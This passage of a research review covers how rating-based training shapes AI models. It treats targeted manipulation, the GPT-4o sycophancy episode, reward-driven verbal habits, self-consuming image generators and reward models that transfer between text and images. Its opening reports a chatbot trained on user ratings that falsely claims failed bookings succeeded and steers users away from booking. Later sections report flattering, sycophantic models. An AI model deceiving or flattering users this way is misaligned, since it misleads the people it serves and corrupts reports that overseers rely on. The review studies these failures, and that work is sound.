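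In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had already undergone safety training and almost always behaved well in most settings, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

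The remedies they tried worked poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapist, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

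Standard tests can miss the problem because they rarely contain the clues that trigger it. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy model scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. To find the problem, developers would have to inspect conversations like those used in training and look at groups of users separately.

Because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, the experiment shows that exploitable ratings can cause targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would give such ratings. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer. Williams and colleagues mention an exception in some of the work by Bai and colleagues, where raters held the conversations themselves and their messages could reveal what they liked to hear.

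### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

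The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. The company believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks users' ratings likely amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

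Changing the weights can have this effect even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 1.0 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.2. With 60% and 40%, agreement leads by 0.1, and optimisation then amplifies agreement. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Automated tests generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the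 wrong decision.

Users' approval therefore influenced the model twice, through the reward and the decision to release it. Like the test with fresh raters, an A/B test based on approval cannot distinguish an amplified bias from a real improvement. Meta could face the same problem, because Han and colleagues propose using their Love reward model to help decide which new versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

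Restoring the old version ended the behaviour, which is good evidence that something in the update caused it. OpenAI did not report training runs that added or removed each change separately, so the role of the thumbs ratings is inferred. Han and colleagues' experiment makes that role more plausible, but they measured hearts, tone and goodbyes, not sycophancy.

### Why users reward flattery

Experiments with people help explain why ratings might favour agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what the participant had done.

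Participants rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. A rating collected at the end of such a conversation would reward the chatbot that left the user less willing to repair the relationship.

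Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair. Similar effects appeared in an experiment where people read a single reply to an imagined conflict, whether they were told it came from a person or an AI.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may have disliked being told they were wrong more than they liked being flattered, so the gap between flattery and a tactful, balanced answer could be smaller. The experiments show how people respond to a sycophantic model, but the researchers did not train a model on the ratings. Their suggestion that such responses have probably already made models more sycophantic is therefore an inference.

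Existing models often take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In one example, from KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, a person had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Forum users answered that people should take their rubbish home, but an AI model replied that hanging it on a tree was reasonable.

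Users' wish to return could add another loop by changing who gives the ratings. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like agreement, and 90% of them stay each month, compared with 80% of the others. After a year, about 80% of the remaining users would like agreement, even though nobody's taste had changed. This remains a conjecture because Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than actual returns.

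### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Model outputs can also enter later training without anyone rating them again. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread this way. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. While investigating its verbal habits, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

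The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference.

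OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The post does not state whether people or a model supplied this reward, so the case is evidence about how a rewarded habit spreads but may not reflect human taste.

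OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of Nerdy outputs, they might also double from 0.05% to 0.1% of ordinary outputs. The same network weights produce both kinds of output.

The habit could also spread through reused outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the favoured outputs mention goblins, and the model then mentions them more often. Developers use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

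OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid them.

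The company reached this explanation by reviewing its records afterwards. The comparison of rewards and the parallel rise in both conditions support it well. However, the post reports no training run without the reward or without the reused examples, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Mentions of goblins were also easy to find because the word is rare. A habit such as hedging or siding with the user slightly too often could spread the same way without anyone thinking to count it.

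### Retraining on the images people choose

People's preferences can also pass from one image generator to a later one through reused outputs. Midjourney, for example, offers users four pictures for each prompt, and they typically enlarge the one they like best. If users publish only their favourites and a later generator trains on those pictures, its training data reflects their preferences, even though its developers never collected any comparisons.

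Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this process leads. In their model, the generator produces K pictures, and a person picks picture x with probability

exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x_k)),

where r is how much people like a picture, and the sum runs over all K pictures. With two pictures, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next generator trains only on the chosen pictures, and the process repeats.

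When K is very large, each round multiplies a picture's probability by exp(r(x)) and then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. This is the reweighting formula for RLHF with β = 1, so t rounds have the same effect as a single RLHF run with β = 1/t. This happens even if no one trains a reward model, keeps the rejected pictures or intends to optimise anything. A smaller K slows the process, because no picture can become more than K times as probable in one round.

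Suppose a generator produces photographic and painterly portraits equally often, and people prefer the photographic one in 62% of direct comparisons. If they choose from four pictures each time, photographic portraits make up 59% of the output after one training round, 87% after five and 98% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

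where r* is the highest reward the first generator can reach. Progress is therefore fastest when the pictures differ most in appeal, and it stops when all of them are equally appealing. In the end, only pictures with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the first generator. The loss of variety seen within a single training run can thus also build up over generations.

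The proof assumes that everyone shares one scale of taste that has an upper limit and never changes. It also assumes that each new generator reproduces the distribution of chosen pictures exactly. Real users disagree, and they may tire of a look once it is very common, which would slow or reverse the process.

Training data also rarely consist only of selected outputs. If half the data in the portrait example always came from the original, evenly divided collection, the share of photographic portraits would level off at about 59%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original data if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs to choose from. With four pictures, the limit is a quarter. The average of exp(r) still ends up higher than in the original data.

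They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them, selected by simulated choices. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever category it assigned to the image. Some categories still grew at the expense of others, although the reward did not specify a category, presumably because they were easier for the classifier to recognise. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose.

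Real data offer less protection when someone selects pictures with bad intent. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated this kind of retraining with deliberately misleading choices and reported that adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the harm.

These experiments intervene on small generators, with a classifier in place of people. For deployed generators, the evidence so far shows only that selected outputs are available for training. Ferbach and colleagues point out that JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only Midjourney pictures that users chose to enlarge. Another dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, includes generated images selected by a model that had learned from people's ratings, and those raters came mostly from a narrow group of Western, educated people. Neither dataset shows that the selected images changed any particular generator.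 To test that, a developer could train two copies of a generator, one with the selected pictures and one with randomly chosen outputs from the same source, and compare what each produces.

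## Whether feedback on text carries over to images, and the reverse

In OpenAI's models, the word "goblin" spread from one chatbot personality to others because the same network generated the text for all of them. A vision-language model also uses one language model to respond to both text and images, so feedback on one kind of answer could change the other.

Feedback can carry over between text and images through the reward model or the policy. A reward model trained on text comparisons in which raters preferred direct answers to evasive ones may also give a low score to an evasive answer about a photograph. RLHF on written questions alone may also make a policy answer more directly about photographs. Most of the evidence concerns reward models, because text comparisons are plentiful and developers want to use them where image comparisons are scarce.

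### Judging answers about images after learning from text

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, as a reward model on one preference dataset at a time. They tested each version on benchmarks with and without images. The table shows accuracy for five of the datasets. RewardBench contains only text.

| Training data | Pairs | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, hallucination only | RewardBench |
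|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 64.1% | 78.7% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 72.4% | 73.2% | 92.4% | 71.4% |
| R1-Reward (images) | 200,000 | 89.4% | 75.6% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Olmo 2 (text) | 378,000 | 80.0% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 81.6% |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 82.3% | 56.1% | 62.6% | 84.0% |

On MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, training on 63,000 text pairs produced a better judge of answers about images than training on 2 million image pairs. R1-Reward scored higher still, but its training data include pairs from the MM-RLHF project. On VL-RewardBench, the text-trained models were far behind, and they did only slightly better than guessing on its hallucination questions.

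Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding text data improves multimodal judging, but these runs replace image data with text. The team also trained a model on seven datasets together, three with images and four without. It scored 79.9% on VL-RewardBench and 90.6% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, slightly higher on each than the best model trained on a single dataset. There is no run on the three image datasets alone, so it is unclear how much the text data contributed.

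In the other direction, adding the three image datasets to the four text datasets made the training data about five times as large but did not improve accuracy on the two text benchmarks. Two text-only language models trained on the same text pairs did better than the vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate reward model for text, with the training system choosing between the two according to the input. Still, training on R1-Reward's image pairs alone gave 76.6% on RewardBench, so image feedback can train a model to judge text fairly well, although it added nothing once the model had enough text feedback.

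### Adding text to the same image data

*MSRL* is a better test of adding text, because Wang and colleagues compared reward models with the same backbone and the same image and video preferences. Their model was first trained on 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons, then on 400,000 more with reinforcement learning. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout this stage. The model was then trained on about 20,000 comparisons in which GPT-5 captions replaced the images and videos, and finally on about 20,000 with the original images and videos.

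The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with a generative reward model trained only on the multimodal preferences.

| Benchmark | Multimodal data only | MSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about images (VL-RewardBench) | 66.6% | 75.9% |
| Answers about images (Multimodal RewardBench) | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Answers about videos (ShareGPTVideo) | 80.6% | 85.5% |
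| Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | 68.3% | 81.4% |

Text accounts for only part of these gains. MSRL was trained in written reasoning, but the comparison model was not. A fairer comparison removes only the text stage from MSRL, which lowers its VL-RewardBench accuracy from 75.9% to 68.8%. By that measure, text accounts for about 7 of the 9 points. Removing the last stage instead lowers accuracy to 72.6%, which is still above the original comparison model, although the caption stage also includes some training on images.

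The method extends *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers. The team trained a reward model on text, then captions, then images, and used it to improve LLaVA-1.5. After training on text and captions, 5,000 image pairs worked about as well as 83,000 image pairs alone. Results were worse with no image pairs, particularly when the team trained the policy by reinforcement learning instead of choosing the best of several answers. A reward model trained on text therefore needs some image feedback, but perhaps not much.

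### What the text data teaches

Earlier experiments showed that reward models can use the wording as a shortcut and ignore the image. Text data might still teach them to follow an argument, recognise a clear answer or judge whether a reply is safe, but not to check the image. If so, it should help most on questions about reasoning, style and safety, and least on hallucinations.

The results from BaseReward partly fit this explanation. Models trained on four text datasets scored between 57.6% and 62.6% on the hallucination questions, while those trained on the three image datasets scored between 78.4% and 95.5%. Some models did learn to judge safety from text. On the safety and bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the model trained on Tülu 3's text pairs scored 94.7%, while the one trained on R1-Reward's image pairs scored 38.2%. But the model trained on Ultra-Hard's text pairs scored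 only 60.2%, and the one trained on MMPR's image pairs scored 97.7%, so the content of a dataset matters as well as its medium.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues' table of VL-RewardBench results probably contains a mistake. For all four text datasets, the reasoning score equals the average of the other two scores, to within rounding. On mathematics in Multimodal RewardBench, the text datasets gave 72.8% to 76.7%, about the same as MMPR (75.1%) and slightly below R1-Reward (79.0%).

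MSRL gives mixed support to the idea that text mainly teaches general judgement. Removing the text stage from the 8-billion-parameter model's training lowered its VL-RewardBench scores by 12.7 points on general questions, 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the full method improved the hallucination score most, by 15.1 points over the model trained without text. In RoVRM, adding text and caption training to the reward model also reduced hallucinations. After reinforcement learning, 23.4% of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions contained one, compared with 29.1% when the reward model had learned only from image pairs.

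One reason may be that MSRL's final model writes a caption before it judges. Checking an answer against a caption is like checking a summary against an article, which text feedback can teach. When Wang and colleagues replaced VL-RewardBench's images with GPT-5's descriptions, their model scored up to 75.5% after the caption stage, almost the same as the finished model with the real images. Some of that accuracy may come from cues in the answers alone, however. Captions also leave out details. If a caption doesn't mention a dog's collar, the model can't use it to catch a false claim about the collar's colour.

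None of these results tests the explanation directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same pairs of answers to two reward models, one with text training and one without, first with the correct image and then with an unrelated one. If text training improves only general judgement, both models should lose about the same amount of accuracy when the image is unrelated. If it also improves checking answers against the image, the text-trained model should lose more. The main experiments in BaseReward, MSRL and RoVRM do not include this comparison.

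### One reward model for pictures and answers

Judging a generated picture and judging an answer about a picture both require comparing words with an image. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning one task helps with the other. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on about 236,000 examples of both tasks, covering images and video, and called the result UnifiedReward. They also trained versions on only one of the tasks.

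| Trained to judge | Answers about images | Answers about videos | Generated images | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6% | 48.2% | 53.2% | 50.2% |
| Answers about images | 47.4% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Answers about videos | 40.2% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Generated images | 41.0% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 55.2% |
| Generated videos | 36.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| All four | 66.1% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |

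Each kind of training improved all four scores. Training on judgements of answers about images raised accuracy on generated images by 8.6 points, not far below the 10.8 points from training on generated images themselves. The first column is harder to interpret, because every version trained on a single task scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Training may partly have reduced a bias in those versions, such as favouring longer answers, without making them accurate at judging.

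Adding generated images to training on answers about images helped most with hallucination questions, where accuracy rose from 38.3% to 52.6%. General and reasoning questions improved by only 2 to 4 points. Many of the added examples mark whether each requested object appears in the picture, and spotting a hallucination takes a similar skill. That similarity could explain the result, but the added examples also made the training set larger, which may also have helped.

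To rule out longer training as the cause, Wang and colleagues repeated the single-task data until each version had as many updates as UnifiedReward. The scores rose by less than 2 points. But repeating examples doesn't add variety, so this control does not rule out more varied data as the cause.

In another of their experiments, the reward model trained on 10,000 examples of each of four tasks. It scored 58.1% on answers about images, compared with 47.4% after training on 50,000 examples of that task alone, so the mixture helped even with fewer examples in total. On generated images, it scored 62.1%, slightly below the 64.0% from about 69,000 examples of that task alone. When data are limited, sharing a reward model across tasks may therefore help more with answers about images than with generated images.

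Adding data for some tasks can also lower accuracy on another. When the team kept 10,000 examples of generated videos and tripled the data for the other three tasks, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, while the other scores rose by about 3 to 4 points. The drop is small, but a developer who looked only at the average score would miss it. Raising the number of video examples to 30,000 brought accuracy on generated videos to 72.9%.

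Accuracy also varies with the base model. After training on the same data, a version based on Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.2% on general questions about images and 68.4% on hallucinations, whereas a version based on LLaVA-OneVision scored 60.6% and 78.4%. Uneven scores across tasks may therefore reflect the base model rather than whether the feedback was on text or images.

Later shared reward models generate reasoning before giving a judgement. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this approach to all four tasks. In the comparison published with MSRL, its model averages 79.1% on generated images, generated videos and answers about videos, compared with 75.0% for UnifiedReward and 80.7% for MSRL's 8-billion-parameter model.

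Feedback from other media also made a small difference to an image generator. Wang and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on pairs chosen by either UnifiedReward or a reward model trained only on generated images. PickScore rose from 57.8 to 68.3 with UnifiedReward and to 66.1 with the image-only model, so the image-only model achieved about four-fifths of the gain. PickScore may share errors with the reward models that chose the pairs.

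### What carries over in the policy

The most controlled evidence on policies comes from the mDPO experiment, in which Bunny's hallucination scores were about the same whether or not its preference pairs included the images. Preference training can therefore change a model's answers about images as much without the images as with them. However, the pairs were about images, and the AI models that labelled them could see the images, so the experiment does not show how feedback on essays or ordinary conversation would affect answers about images.

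RoVRM includes a test with more general text feedback. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 itself with DPO on text pairs, then caption pairs, then image pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 17.6% of its image descriptions, compared with 22.2% after DPO on image pairs alone. Its descriptions covered about as many objects as before, so it had not simply learned to say less. The method also selected its training pairs more carefully, and the researchers did not separate the effect of the text pairs from that of the captions.

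These tests measure hallucination and general helpfulness, not whether a model's tone, preferred length, tendency to refuse or habit of agreeing with the user stays the same when an image is added. Tone and length seem likely to carry over, because the same language model generates the text with or without an image. Agreement with a claim the user types also seems likely to carry over, unless the picture clearly contradicts it. Refusals may carry over less reliably, because the model must first recognise that it should decline a request, and part of that request may now be in the image.

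There is even less evidence on whether feedback on images carries over to text. Zhang and colleagues used BaseReward to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and its win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation about images, rose from 48.4% to 54.0%. All their tests of the trained model involved images, so they would not have detected whether it also became chattier or more agreeable in plain text.

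Feedback could also carry over within models that both read and generate images, because feedback on pictures can change weights that also produce answers. Janus-Pro, the generator in Hong and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking, is one such model. *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) trains both abilities together on 22,000 samples, each with a real image, a prompt for generating a picture, and a question with its answer. A joint reward combines the scores for the two tasks, with a coefficient to balance them. A wrong answer could therefore be rewarded because the picture produced alongside it was good, although such errors should partly cancel out over many samples.

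### Comparisons that isolate the medium

Most of these comparisons change more than the medium. BaseReward keeps the backbone fixed, but its datasets differ in size, subject and labels. In UnifiedReward's data, people voted on many of the generated images, while a language model supplied the preferences for answers about videos. MSRL keeps the backbone and the multimodal data fixed but adds hundreds of thousands of text comparisons. These comparisons show whether a particular mixture of data is useful to a developer, but not whether the same feedback has a different effect in another medium.

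The mDPO experiment and the reward models trained without images in *The Devil Is in the Details* isolate the effect of the medium by removing images from otherwise identical pairs. Both cover only feedback on answers about images, and neither tests tone, refusals or sycophancy.

Researchers could run a fuller test with the caption data in RoVRM and MSRL. They could train one copy of a model on comparisons with images and another on the same comparisons with captions instead, keeping the answers and labels identical. They could then test both copies with images and with text alone, and measure response length, refusals and agreement with false claims as well as accuracy. To rule out differences caused by details missing from the captions, they would need to choose comparisons that a rater could judge equally well from the caption or the image.
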